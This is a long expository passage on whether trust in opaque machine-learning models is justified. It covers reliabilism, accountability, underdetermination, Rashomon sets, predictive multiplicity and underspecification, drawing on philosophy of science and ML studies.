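Opacity matters less if scientists use a model's output only as a hint. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) takes its main example from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of a knot were related to an algebraic property called its signature, but they didn't know how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so there was probably a relationship to find. They then measured which geometric quantities affected the predictions most and used the top three to form a conjecture. They later proved a refined version of it. Nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem, because the proof doesn't depend on the network.

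This defends a good deal of science that uses opaque models, but it does not help a radiologist who has only the model's output. Duede argues that when the output is itself the finding, people cannot justify relying on a network the way they justify relying on an instrument or an expert.

A Geiger counter works because radiation causes an electrical charge to form in its tube. People who don't understand the instrument can still learn the conditions under which it works and rely on that process. No such causal process connects a network's output with its subject, since the network is a mathematical function fitted to data. Scientists know the principles behind simulations, which are also functions of a kind, but not those behind a network.

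The comparison with experts fails for a related reason. A physicist who can't follow a mathematician's proof may accept the theorem anyway, because she has reason to think other mathematicians have checked the proof. But even if there are reasons for a network's outputs, nobody can check them.

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but that philosophers have yet to explain how. Still, his comparison weakens the analogy with Galileo's telescope. Mercury expands with heat in the same way every time, so you can infer a lot about a thermometer's other readings from a few tests. You may learn much less about how a network will handle an unusual case, even from a few thousand tests.

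### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque system

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, objects that reliabilists leave out the role of trust between people. No member of a large research team can check everything her colleagues do. She has to trust them to be honest and careful, and they could betray her. Scientists can also depend on instruments they don't understand, provided that someone else understands them and answers for them. Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement:

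1. Scientists may depend on something they cannot check only if they can trust some accountable person to answer for it.
2. AI systems are not accountable agents, so a person has to answer for them.
3. Nobody can take full responsibility for an instrument without fully grasping how it works.
4. Nobody fully grasps how an opaque AI system works.
5. So scientists who depend on opaque AI systems have nobody they can properly trust to answer for them.

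One of Koskinen's examples is a small, brightly coloured patch that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. If someone prints it and puts it in a scene, image classifiers label the picture as a toaster, and it isn't entirely clear why. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists actually use opaque systems, but she objects that they treat trust as mere reliance and don't address responsibility.

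Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, notes that many models in science, such as linear regressions and decision trees, aren't opaque. For opaque models, he rejects premise 3. He argues that parents are responsible for damage their three-year-old does, even though they don't know what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully know what goes on in their own brains either, so premise 3 would imply that they can't take responsibility for their own conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough if people can design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable and meets accepted standards. He also worries that developers could use premise 3 as an excuse, by saying that nobody is fully responsible for their product because nobody understands it.

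Koskinen can answer the example of the child more easily than the point about scientists' own minds. The law can make parents pay for a broken window without assuming they could have predicted it, but Koskinen needs someone whose word other scientists can trust.

*Of opaque oracles* offers a counterexample from biology. AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Nobody knows everything it learned in training. In 2020, its developers entered it in a blind competition in which the organisers gave out sequences of proteins whose structures were not yet public. *Of opaque oracles* argues that scientists are justified in relying on such a system if experiments have shown it to be reliable in the relevant context and trustworthy researchers did the testing.

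This looks like a good answer to Koskinen. A tester can take responsibility for her tests without understanding the network, and she can betray her colleagues, in Koskinen's sense, by being careless or dishonest. But even an honest tester can vouch only for the kinds of cases she has tested.

### Choosing the population

For models, the generality problem is largely about choosing the population of cases. Buijsman argued in 2024 that measuring how reliable a process is requires a way to determine the range of cases to measure it over. That choice can greatly change the measured reliability.

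Suppose, generously, that Wu and Zhang's network correctly classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. In their collection of about 730 photographs of criminals and 1,120 of other people, it would flag about 694 of the criminals and 56 of the others, so about 93% of those flagged would be criminals. In a town of 10,000 people of whom 1% are criminals, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so only 16% of those flagged would be criminals. A police officer who believed that everyone flagged by this same network was a criminal would therefore be following a reliable process with the photographs but a very unreliable one in the town.

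Anyone who knows the share of criminals can predict that drop. Other drops are harder to foresee. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. (The local doctors could have been wrong, of course, but that would be another thing to find out.)

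Durán also discusses a network from 2015 that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct, but the prediction reflected the care those patients had received. If a hospital sent them home because of their low scores, they would lose that care, and the scores would no longer be right.

Measuring reliability over cases as similar as possible to the one at hand requires deciding which similarities matter, and the narrower the population, the fewer tested cases it contains. If 100 of a hospital's 1,000 test patients are over 80, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 27% chance that the accuracy estimate for that group is off by ten percentage points or more. If only three of those 100 also have kidney disease, the hospital has practically no estimate for patients like them.

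Reliabilists can answer that they never meant to rely on a test score alone. Durán's definition already refers to an appropriate range of cases, which expert knowledge can help determine. Doboszewski and Elder forbid using an opaque method in unexplored domains unless independent methods agree with it. These rules are sensible, but they mean that a record of success justifies trust only when combined with a judgement about where the record applies, and that judgement can't come from the record itself.

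### Rare disasters and moral reasons

Humphreys raises a different problem for reliabilists. A face-recognition program that is nearly always right might identify an innocent person as the culprit in a serious crime. One mistake hardly changes the program's accuracy, but Humphreys thinks the mistake can be bad enough that people should no longer call the program reliable.

Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that had always worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the software to store. Formal verification would have caught the fault, so a reliabilist could have had grounds for doubt before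 the launch despite the software's good record. The reply is fair, though it is much easier to identify the missing check after a failure than before it.

Other critics think reliability is not enough where a decision needs moral justification. Andrew Smart and colleagues argued in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) that people tend to adopt reliabilism about machine learning without noticing, and that high-stakes uses need human procedures that can justify the decision morally, in addition to reliability. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* draws a more moderate conclusion from similar concerns. Because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences, people cannot responsibly assume without justification that a system's results are correct, and computational reliabilism is one way to provide it.

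A reliabilist can accept most of this. Reliabilism only addresses whether a judge may believe a prediction, which is a different question from whether she may imprison someone because of it. The two questions are still connected. If a mistake would send someone to prison, it seems reasonable to demand a more reliable process before believing the prediction at all.

### Two models with the same record

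If reliabilists are right, opacity alone doesn't make trust in a model unjustified, because justified trust doesn't require access to the model's workings. Underdetermination is harder for reliabilists to dismiss, because the record of success is part of the evidence that fits more than one model.

The two rules for predicting which patients will return to hospital have identical records. Someone who judges them by their records must approve of both, even though they give different predictions for the 45-year-old who takes six medicines. One of them may be more reliable for patients like him. Simple reliabilism would then favour beliefs based on that rule, but a doctor who can't tell which rule is more reliable can't use this to choose between them.

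The problem can also arise for familiar kinds of patient. Suppose two models each give the right yes-or-no answer for 950 of 1,000 test patients, and disagree about 60 of them. Exactly one model is right about each of those 60, and since the models have the same total, each must be right about 30. A doctor who knows only her own model's record can expect it to be right 95% of the time. But if she learns that the other model disagrees about her patient, the chance that hers is right, based on the same test results, falls to 50%.

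Duede cites this sort of conflict as a reason that test accuracy alone can't justify relying on a model. Training often yields many networks that score equally well but behave very differently in use, and their opacity makes it hard to rule out the bad ones. But the readmission rules aren't opaque at all, and the doctor still can't resolve the conflict between them.

Durán's other indicators might help the doctor. If she knows that taking many medicines tends to bring people back to hospital whatever their age, she has a reason to prefer one rule. Her medical knowledge then decides between the rules, since their records are the same. If she has no such knowledge, she can do what the astronomers did and believe only what the competing models agree on. But she has to decide whether to send her patient home, and can't leave the question open for years as the astronomers could with the positions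 of the bright spots.

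## The view that the evidence does not settle which model to trust

A doctor choosing between two readmission rules with identical track records faces a problem that philosophers of science have discussed for more than a century. Most of them asked what reason people have to believe the scientific theory they hold if the evidence supports a rival just as well. The same question applies to trained models.

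*Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis* distinguishes the claim that evidence cannot prove a theory from the claim that it cannot even make the theory probable. The first claim is true of practically every theory, but it need not worry anyone, because people can have good reasons for beliefs they can't prove. Trust in a model would be unjustified only if something closer to the second claim were true.

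### Duhem, Quine and two kinds of underdetermination

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from it, they need further assumptions, for example about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

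Duhem's main example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells, is Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Newton's view that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the reverse, which is what Foucault seemed to find. Duhem argued that the result counted against Newton's system of optics as a whole, so someone determined to keep the particles could have changed another part of the system.

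Astronomers have tried this sort of repair with mixed success. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. This led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Only Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit.

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but doesn't see any when she gets there, can give up that belief, or she can decide that she is on the wrong street or even hallucinating. Quine thought some of these responses were more sensible than others. He thought people prefer small, simple changes to their beliefs, but that the experience doesn't determine this preference.

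Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, calls this *holist* underdetermination. It affects models too. The astronomers whose simulations of Sagittarius A* failed, for example, couldn't tell which part was wrong.

*Contrastive* underdetermination is the possibility that the same evidence supports two or more theories equally well. Duhem saw this problem too, noting that even if Foucault had refuted the particle theory, light might have turned out to be something neither side had imagined. The doctor with two readmission rules faces this kind of underdetermination.

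### Curves, emeralds and unseen patients

Suppose someone measures a quantity three times and gets 0 at time 0, 1 at time 1 and 2 at time 2. The line *y* = *x* passes through all three points. So does the curve *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), because the added term is zero at all three times. At time 3 the line predicts 3 and the curve predicts 9. A fourth measurement will rule out at least one of them, but adding a term that is zero at all four times to any curve that fits the four measurements gives another curve that fits them. However many measurements there are, infinitely many curves fit them all.

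Nelson Goodman's 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* cast doubt on the natural reason for choosing the line, which is that it is simpler. The book introduced the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, say the first day of 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that any emerald nobody examines before that date is blue.

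Which hypothesis looks simpler depends on the words one starts with. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention the date to define "green", since a green thing is one that is grue if someone examines it before 2040 and bleen if nobody does. Goodman's own solution was that "green" has a history of use in successful predictions and "grue" doesn't, which is a fact about people's habits that nobody could learn by looking at emeralds.

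Nobody seriously expects blue emeralds, but the example shows that fit with past data cannot determine how to extend the data, so something else has to. In machine learning, this is done by a method's inductive assumptions, which go beyond the data and lead the method to select one model that fits the data over another.

David Wolpert proved something similar about learning methods in his no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1996. Suppose a hospital records three yes-or-no facts about each patient, which makes eight kinds of patient, and its records cover six of them. For the other two kinds, there are four possibilities: both return within a month, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. A method that predicts "return" for both kinds gets both right in one case, neither in another, and one in each of the remaining two. Averaged over the four cases, it gets one out of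 two right, and so does any other pair of predictions.

Every learning method has the same accuracy on cases outside its training data when that accuracy is averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases. With yes-or-no labels, this average is 50%. A method that looks for sensible patterns does no better on this average than one that looks for perverse patterns or flips a coin.

Some people conclude that no learning method is better justified than any other. That would follow if every labelling were equally likely, but then the records would carry no information about other patients. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald give another reply in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021). The sceptical conclusion treats learning methods as taking in only data. Such a method must contain its own inductive assumptions, which need a defence. But many standard methods also take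 in a class of candidate functions, which developers choose for the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that these methods can be justified relative to that class.

For example, suppose developers have 10,000 training examples and a class of 1,000 rules. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is a better than 99% chance that every rule's error on the examples is within 2.5 percentage points of its true error. If so, the rule that fits the examples best is at most five points worse than the best rule in the class, whatever distribution the examples came from.

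This guarantee is a good answer to the sceptic about learning, but it doesn't help the doctor much. All 1,000 rules might be bad, and deep learning searches classes too rich for such a guarantee. When several rules in the class fit about equally well, the guarantee also gives no reason to pick one over the others.

### Whether serious rivals exist

Philosophers disagree about how often real theories have rivals that fit the evidence equally well. André Kukla offered a recipe for producing one from any theory: suppose that the world behaves as the theory says while somebody is observing it, and differently the rest of the time. Kyle Stanford thinks such rivals are no more of a problem for science than Descartes's deceiving demon, who would cast doubt on every belief anyone has. Philip Kitcher wants to see an actual rival before he considers whether it threatens his confidence. (Larry Laudan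 and Jarrett Leplin add that evidence can favour one of two theories even if both have the same observable consequences.)

Kyle Stanford thinks there is a better argument from history. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well as the ones they accepted. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body produces particles that collect in the reproductive cells and carry a parent's traits to its offspring. In 1875 Francis Galton proposed instead that parents and children resemble each other because the same hereditary material, passed down the generations, shapes them both. Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, recounts Stanford's claim that an explanation like Galton's had never occurred to Darwin. If scientists often miss good alternatives, their present theories probably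 have some that nobody has thought of yet.

P. D. Magnus objects that whether a rival is serious depends on what people know and assume at the time. Physicists moved from Newton to Einstein partly because of new findings, so the two theories were never equal competitors. If Kyle Stanford means only that some hypothesis or other would have fitted the old data, the "grue" example had already shown that. The objection seems right about Einstein but has less force against the example of Darwin and Galton, who worked only a few years apart.

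Kitcher's demand is much easier to meet in machine learning, because a developer who wonders whether her network has a rival can train another network instead of waiting for someone like Galton to propose one.

Ties between rivals also differ in how long they last. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (Ferreira, Wolf and Read, 2025) distinguishes temporary underdetermination from permanent. Cosmologists don't yet know whether the dark energy that speeds up the universe's expansion is constant or changes over time, but because better measurements could settle the question, this underdetermination is temporary. Ferreira and colleagues call the underdetermination permanent for theories of inflation, a burst of rapid expansion that most cosmologists think happened in the very early universe, because the theories' predictions can be too close for any realistic measurement to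 separate. Observations provide only a handful of numbers about inflation, while a catalogue of proposed theories listed 118 in 2014 and 283 by 2024. Many of these are still viable, and physicists can now generate more automatically.

Even if one kind of evidence can never break a tie between two models, another kind might. In 1905 Einstein worked out the size of water molecules from the jittering of pollen grains. Watching pollen would never have revealed the structure of atoms, but physicists learned much of it from spectroscopy, the study of the light that substances emit and absorb. Likewise, a different kind of record could break the tie between the two readmission rules.

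### Two epidemics that start alike

Underdetermination can be serious even in a model with only two unknown numbers. The standard simple model of an epidemic divides a population of *N* people into those who can still catch the disease (*S*), those who have it (*I*) and those who have recovered. Infected people pass it on at a rate *β* and recover at a rate *γ*, so the number infected changes each day by about *βI*(*S*/*N*) − *γI*. At the start almost everyone can still catch the disease, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the number infected grows at the rate *β* − *γ*. Researchers can therefore estimate *β* − *γ* from early counts of infected people, but not *β* or *γ* separately.

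Suppose ten people in a city of a million are infected. One forecaster uses a transmission rate of 0.4 a day and a recovery rate of 0.2, and another uses 0.5 and 0.3. Both get a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so both predict about 164 infected people after two weeks. If the city observes that number, both predictions are accurate.

In this model the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* is the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate. The first forecaster's *R* is 2, so infections peak at about 15% of the population. The second's is about 1.67, so they peak at about 9%. The city therefore has to prepare for either 153,000 or 94,000 people being ill at once, and the first two weeks of counts give no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

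D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an epidemic from the model itself, so the right answer was among the candidates. They then fitted the two numbers to early data by gradient descent. The forecast depended on the search's arbitrary starting value, and some forecasts that fitted the data equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

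The two models' forecasts diverge as people become immune, though perhaps too late for the city to prepare. Doctors could distinguish the models sooner by finding out how long patients remain infectious, since the first model implies an average of five days and the second just over three. In practice, epidemiologists do use outside information like this.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman brought the problem to machine learning in 2001. He noticed that a class of functions often contains many very different functions with about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give contradictory but plausible accounts of a crime. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, remarks that the effect grew as models became more accurate, though one might have expected it to fade. It grew because developers got the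 extra accuracy by searching ever richer classes.

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives the usual definition of the set of good models, the Rashomon set:

*R*(*ε*) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε* }

Here *F* is the class of candidate models, *L*(*f*) is the average loss of model *f* on the data, *f*\* is the model with the lowest loss, and *ε* is a small tolerance. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and *ε* is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that gets at most 11% wrong. These sets can be large even for simple models. Parikh cites work that found more than 1,000 small decision trees within 1% of the best one for predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

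Whether the models in the set are equally well supported depends on *ε* and on the choice of loss. With 1,000 test cases, chance can easily produce a one-point gap between two equally good models. With a million, a one-point gap is almost certainly real, and the worse model has less support even if *ε* is large enough to include it. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) lets developers define the set by several measures at once. Two models with the same overall accuracy may no longer tie once a hospital also compares their accuracy for patients over 80.

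Models in a Rashomon set can still give everyone the same prediction. When they don't, researchers speak of predictive multiplicity. In the definition that *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) uses, a single person who gets a different prediction from a near-best model is enough. To measure how much conflict there is, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two quantities in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), both of which start from a baseline model, usually the best one:

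- **Ambiguity** is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that would change if developers replaced the baseline with a single other model from the set.

Suppose the baseline is right about 85 of 100 patients and has ten rivals. Each rival disagrees with it about a separate pair of patients and is right about one of them, so all eleven models are equally accurate. The discrepancy is 2%, because switching to any one rival changes two predictions. The ambiguity is 20%, because 20 patients would get a different prediction from some rival. Discrepancy is the more useful measure for a hospital manager who wants to know how disruptive a switch would be. Ambiguity is the share of patients whose prediction depends on which model she picked.

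Marx and colleagues applied both measures to records of American defendants from the COMPAS dataset. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports their finding that a model only 1% less accurate than the baseline could disagree with it about more than 17% of people, and that 44% of predictions depended on the choice of model. For violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of Black defendants, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

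A different group can be worst affected on a similar task. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to models that output probabilities. For models that predict rearrest, it reports an ambiguity of 39% for Black defendants, 49% for white defendants and 98% for Hispanic defendants. The amount of conflict also depends on the performance measure used to define the set of models. So an ambiguity figure means little unless the reader knows which models count as rivals and what counts as a conflict.

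### Fifty copies of one network

Marx and colleagues used simple linear models, whose Rashomon set a computer can search systematically. That isn't feasible for a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled the set instead. They trained the same network many times on the same data and changed only something that should not matter, usually the random seed, a number that determines such things as the initial weights. They checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out accuracy and then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary test doesn't cover.

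| Task | Copies | Held-out performance | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Classifying photographs (BiT, a larger network) | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
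| Rating how similar two sentences are (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations for jobs and the share of women in them: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | The same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and their ordinary scores did little to predict which copies would do well. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test photographs and 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. The copies were right about only 26% of the unusual photographs, so many of those disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, which makes the 51% less alarming. Copies of the larger network disagreed less often, but they still disagreed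 on 25% of the unusual photographs.

The medical evidence was weaker. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of them produced similarly accurate probabilities for the familiar cameras but not for the new one. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions also varied in accuracy across skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most skin types, and D'Amour and colleagues present that result only as exploratory.

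They found the same thing in models that anyone can read. They built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different variant to represent each group. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people. On people from other backgrounds, their errors varied far more, and a model's rank in one population barely predicted its rank in the other (the correlation was 0.135).

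These failures differ from those caused by an ordinary shortcut. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues studied a network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training data, so any model that fitted those data as well as possible would have used them. If a shortcut improves the fit in this way, every copy should have the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues' copies had different defects, so the data did not determine which features to use. Some copies were better than others, but developers couldn't have identified them from the held-out scores alone.

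### Why so many models fit equally well

Parikh sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect by whether more data would help. *Statistical* causes are small samples and noise. If a hospital has only a few hundred records, many rules will fit them about equally well, and most of these ties will break as it collects more. *Structural* causes remain however many records of the same kind it collects. If nobody writes down whether patients live alone, for instance, a million more records won't show how much living alone matters. *Procedural* causes are choices in the training itself, such as when to stop it or which optimiser to use. (An optimiser is the rule by which training updates the weights.)

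Many different settings of a network's weights can have equally low loss, which Parikh also counts as a structural cause. Some of these settings make the same predictions, so counting settings can greatly exaggerate the number of rival models. Swapping the two hidden units of the pharmacy's network, for example, changes the list of weights but not which patients it flags, and the units in a layer of *k* can be ordered in *k*! ways. Other settings do make different predictions, and it is hard in practice to separate structural causes from procedural ones. Parikh cites D'Amour and colleagues' experiments under both.

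Two studies from 2026 isolate some of the procedural causes. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network with each of three optimisers to forecast how much American share prices would fluctuate the next day. They ran each combination 13 times and tested it on 564,795 held-out observations. In 59 of 66 comparisons between combinations, they detected no difference in average error. The errors could still have differed, but in 45 comparisons the researchers also showed that any difference was within a small margin.

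They then gave the optimisers the same initial weights and the same order of examples, so that chance could not explain any difference. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two optimisers produced forecasts that were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than repeated runs of either one alone. The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. So each network's forecasts were much closer to the other networks' forecasts than to the actual values, and for many purposes the choice of network wouldn't matter. But for simulated investors who ranked shares by the forecasts, the amount of trading required varied by up to 58% between models, though returns relative to risk were similar.

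Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets. They varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the examples, or which units the training temporarily switched off (dropout). On the three datasets that were tables of numbers, the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement. On the two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference.

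Changing the order of the examples often produced more near-best models than changing the initial weights, but those models agreed with each other more, so a larger Rashomon set did not mean more disagreement. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and mostly stayed below 20% on pictures of clothing. A single differing prediction among up to 100 networks makes a picture ambiguous, so ambiguity can be much higher than the rate at which two models disagree. The CIFAR-10 networks were right about 86% of the time, and two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so a typical pair disagreed on at most about 28% of the pictures.

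Both studies show that a prediction can depend on choices developers have no reason for, although the networks were small, so the results don't show how much two training runs of a current chatbot would differ. Ganesh and colleagues, who reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity, distinguish choices that developers make deliberately for their effects, choices they make by convention, and arbitrary choices such as the seed. If someone objects to an outcome, a developer can defend a deliberate choice but can't give a reason for having used one seed instead of another.

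### How a rival undermines a prediction

Suppose a doctor believes that her patient will be back within a month, and her only reason is that a model predicts it. The argument that underdetermination undermines her belief is short:

1. The doctor's reason for relying on model A's prediction is a body of evidence, such as A's test record.
2. The same evidence supports model B equally well, and B predicts that the patient won't be back.
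3. Evidence that supports two opposite predictions equally gives no reason to prefer either.
4. So the doctor's evidence gives her no reason to prefer A's prediction.

The argument uses no premise about how A or B works. B's prediction acts as an undercutting defeater for A's only for patients about whom the two models disagree. It weakens the reason to trust A's prediction without showing that the prediction is false, since B may be the one that is wrong.

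Premise 2 is the hardest to establish, because the tie must hold given everything the doctor knows. Equal test scores aren't enough if her medical knowledge favours one model. Even if it doesn't, one model whose prediction differs from the rest may not create a tie. If 49 of 50 equally well-supported copies predict that the patient will return, she seems to have some reason to expect him.

But the count of 49 to 1 is not simply a fact about the evidence. When D'Amour and colleagues changed the distribution from which they drew the starting values in their epidemic simulation, the spread of forecasts changed as well, although the data were the same. Another way of generating the copies might have split them 30 to 20. The doctor can treat the vote as evidence only if she has some reason to think that the training procedure favours models that are more likely to be right. (For a similar reason,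 D'Amour doubts that averaging the models solves the problem.)

Agreement among all 50 copies isn't conclusive either. Retraining with new seeds explores only a small part of the Rashomon set, and the copies may all share an assumption that a different kind of model would not have. There could also be a good alternative that has never occurred to the developers, as there was for Darwin. But as with the red lamp, a bare possibility can't be enough to defeat a belief, so the argument needs a standard for which rivals count. Any standard would be odd if it excluded a model that the hospital could have used if its developers had typed a different seed.

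## The view that having many equally good models is harmless or useful

Some philosophers think their colleagues have greatly exaggerated the problem of underdetermination. Some computer scientists go further and welcome having many equally accurate models, because developers can then choose one that is also fair or easy to interpret.

### Equal fit without equal support

Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that the usual arguments for underdetermination confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. It is logically possible for Quine's visitor to Elm Street to decide that she is hallucinating, but Quine had to show that this could be reasonable, and Laudan thinks he never did. Quine examined only the rule of rejecting any theory that has made a false prediction, and other rules might still favour one theory over another.

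Laudan distinguishes several claims that people run together:

- Indefinitely many incompatible theories imply any finite body of evidence.
- Every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well.
- The evidence supports every theory as well as it supports any of its rivals.

He accepts only the first claim, which he considers too weak to worry anyone. He complains that people defend it and then draw conclusions that need a much stronger one. He may be right about the philosophers he criticises, but doubts about a model don't require the last claim. A doctor has a problem if even one equally well-supported rival to her model makes the opposite prediction about her patient.

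In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that two theories can have the same observable consequences and still differ in how well the evidence supports them. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), Norton retells their example of a claim that regularly reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. The claim implies that boys who read scripture will reach puberty. They do, but this is no evidence for the claim, because people who reject it expect the same thing. Observations can also support a claim that doesn't imply them. Seeing one black crow gives some support to the belief that another crow is black.

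Norton thinks the case for underdetermination depends on a crude view of evidence, on which an observation equally supports every theory that implies it. The theory that the world began in 4004 BC with all its fossils already in the ground fits the fossils as well as ordinary geology does, but nothing about them supports 4004 BC over 8008 BC. On a stricter view, an observation supports a hypothesis only if it would probably not have occurred had the hypothesis been false. This is why randomised trials are so informative. If the only systematic difference between two groups of patients is that one group took a drug, a difference in recovery supports the hypothesis that the drug works over its rivals.

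In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton also argues that ties between competing theories are unstable. The facts a theory has already established allow scientists to infer more facts from it, so a small lead tends to grow. For example, some geese that live on land have webbed feet. Darwin could explain this by their descent from geese that swam, whereas people who believed in the separate creation of each species had to suppose that the creator had wanted it that way. Each case like this made natural selection more credible and gave scientists more reason to use it elsewhere. Norton concedes that while the evidence is still fragmentary, it may not single out one theory.

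### Rivals made by retraining

Some of this also applies to trained models, since two models can have equal test scores without being equally well supported. If one network diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs and another from annotations in the margin of the image, a radiologist who knows this has good reason to prefer the first, whatever their scores.

Rival machine learning models are harder to dismiss as contrived than the rival hypotheses philosophers invent, such as a young Earth with old fossils. Norton notes that scientists can reject such a hypothesis because no reliable method produced it. But D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network using the same procedure, so any reason the procedure gives for trusting one copy applies equally to the other 49.

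Norton also suspects that when a short argument can show that two theories have identical observable consequences, they may be the same theory in different words. That fairly describes two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, but not two that make different predictions.

*Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* (Worrall, 2009) distinguishes theories that fit the same data so far from theories that share every observable consequence, which is a much stronger condition. Rival models that disagree about future patients meet only the weaker condition, so those patients' outcomes can favour one model over the other. Suppose two models disagree about 6% of patients, and one of them is right about 60% of these. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a hospital would need outcomes for about 200 such patients, and so for more than 3,000 patients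 altogether, which a large hospital could collect.

But waiting for evidence to break ties is less satisfactory with models than with theories. The doctor has to decide about her patient today, and a bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. The feedback that Norton describes is also weaker. Darwin's success with geese was a reason to expect success with other animals, because the same process had supposedly shaped them all. A network that beats its rival on patients over 80 may do no better on 30-year-olds. And when developers retrain on the new records, they can produce new rivals that fit those records too.

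### Averaging, abstaining and reconciling

Statisticians don't have to find the best model if they can make use of several. The simplest way is to average their forecasts. If *M* models give a patient the probabilities *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, their average is *f̄*, and *y* is 1 if the patient returns to hospital and 0 otherwise, then:

average of (*f*ᵢ − *y*)² = (*f̄* − *y*)² + average of (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)²

The left side is the models' average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared error of the averaged forecast, and the second measures how much the models disagree. So the averaged forecast does at least as well as the models do on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. If two models give 0.9 and 0.5 to a patient who does return, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The averaged forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. Still, the best single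 model may do better than the averaged forecast, and the choice of which models to average remains arbitrary.

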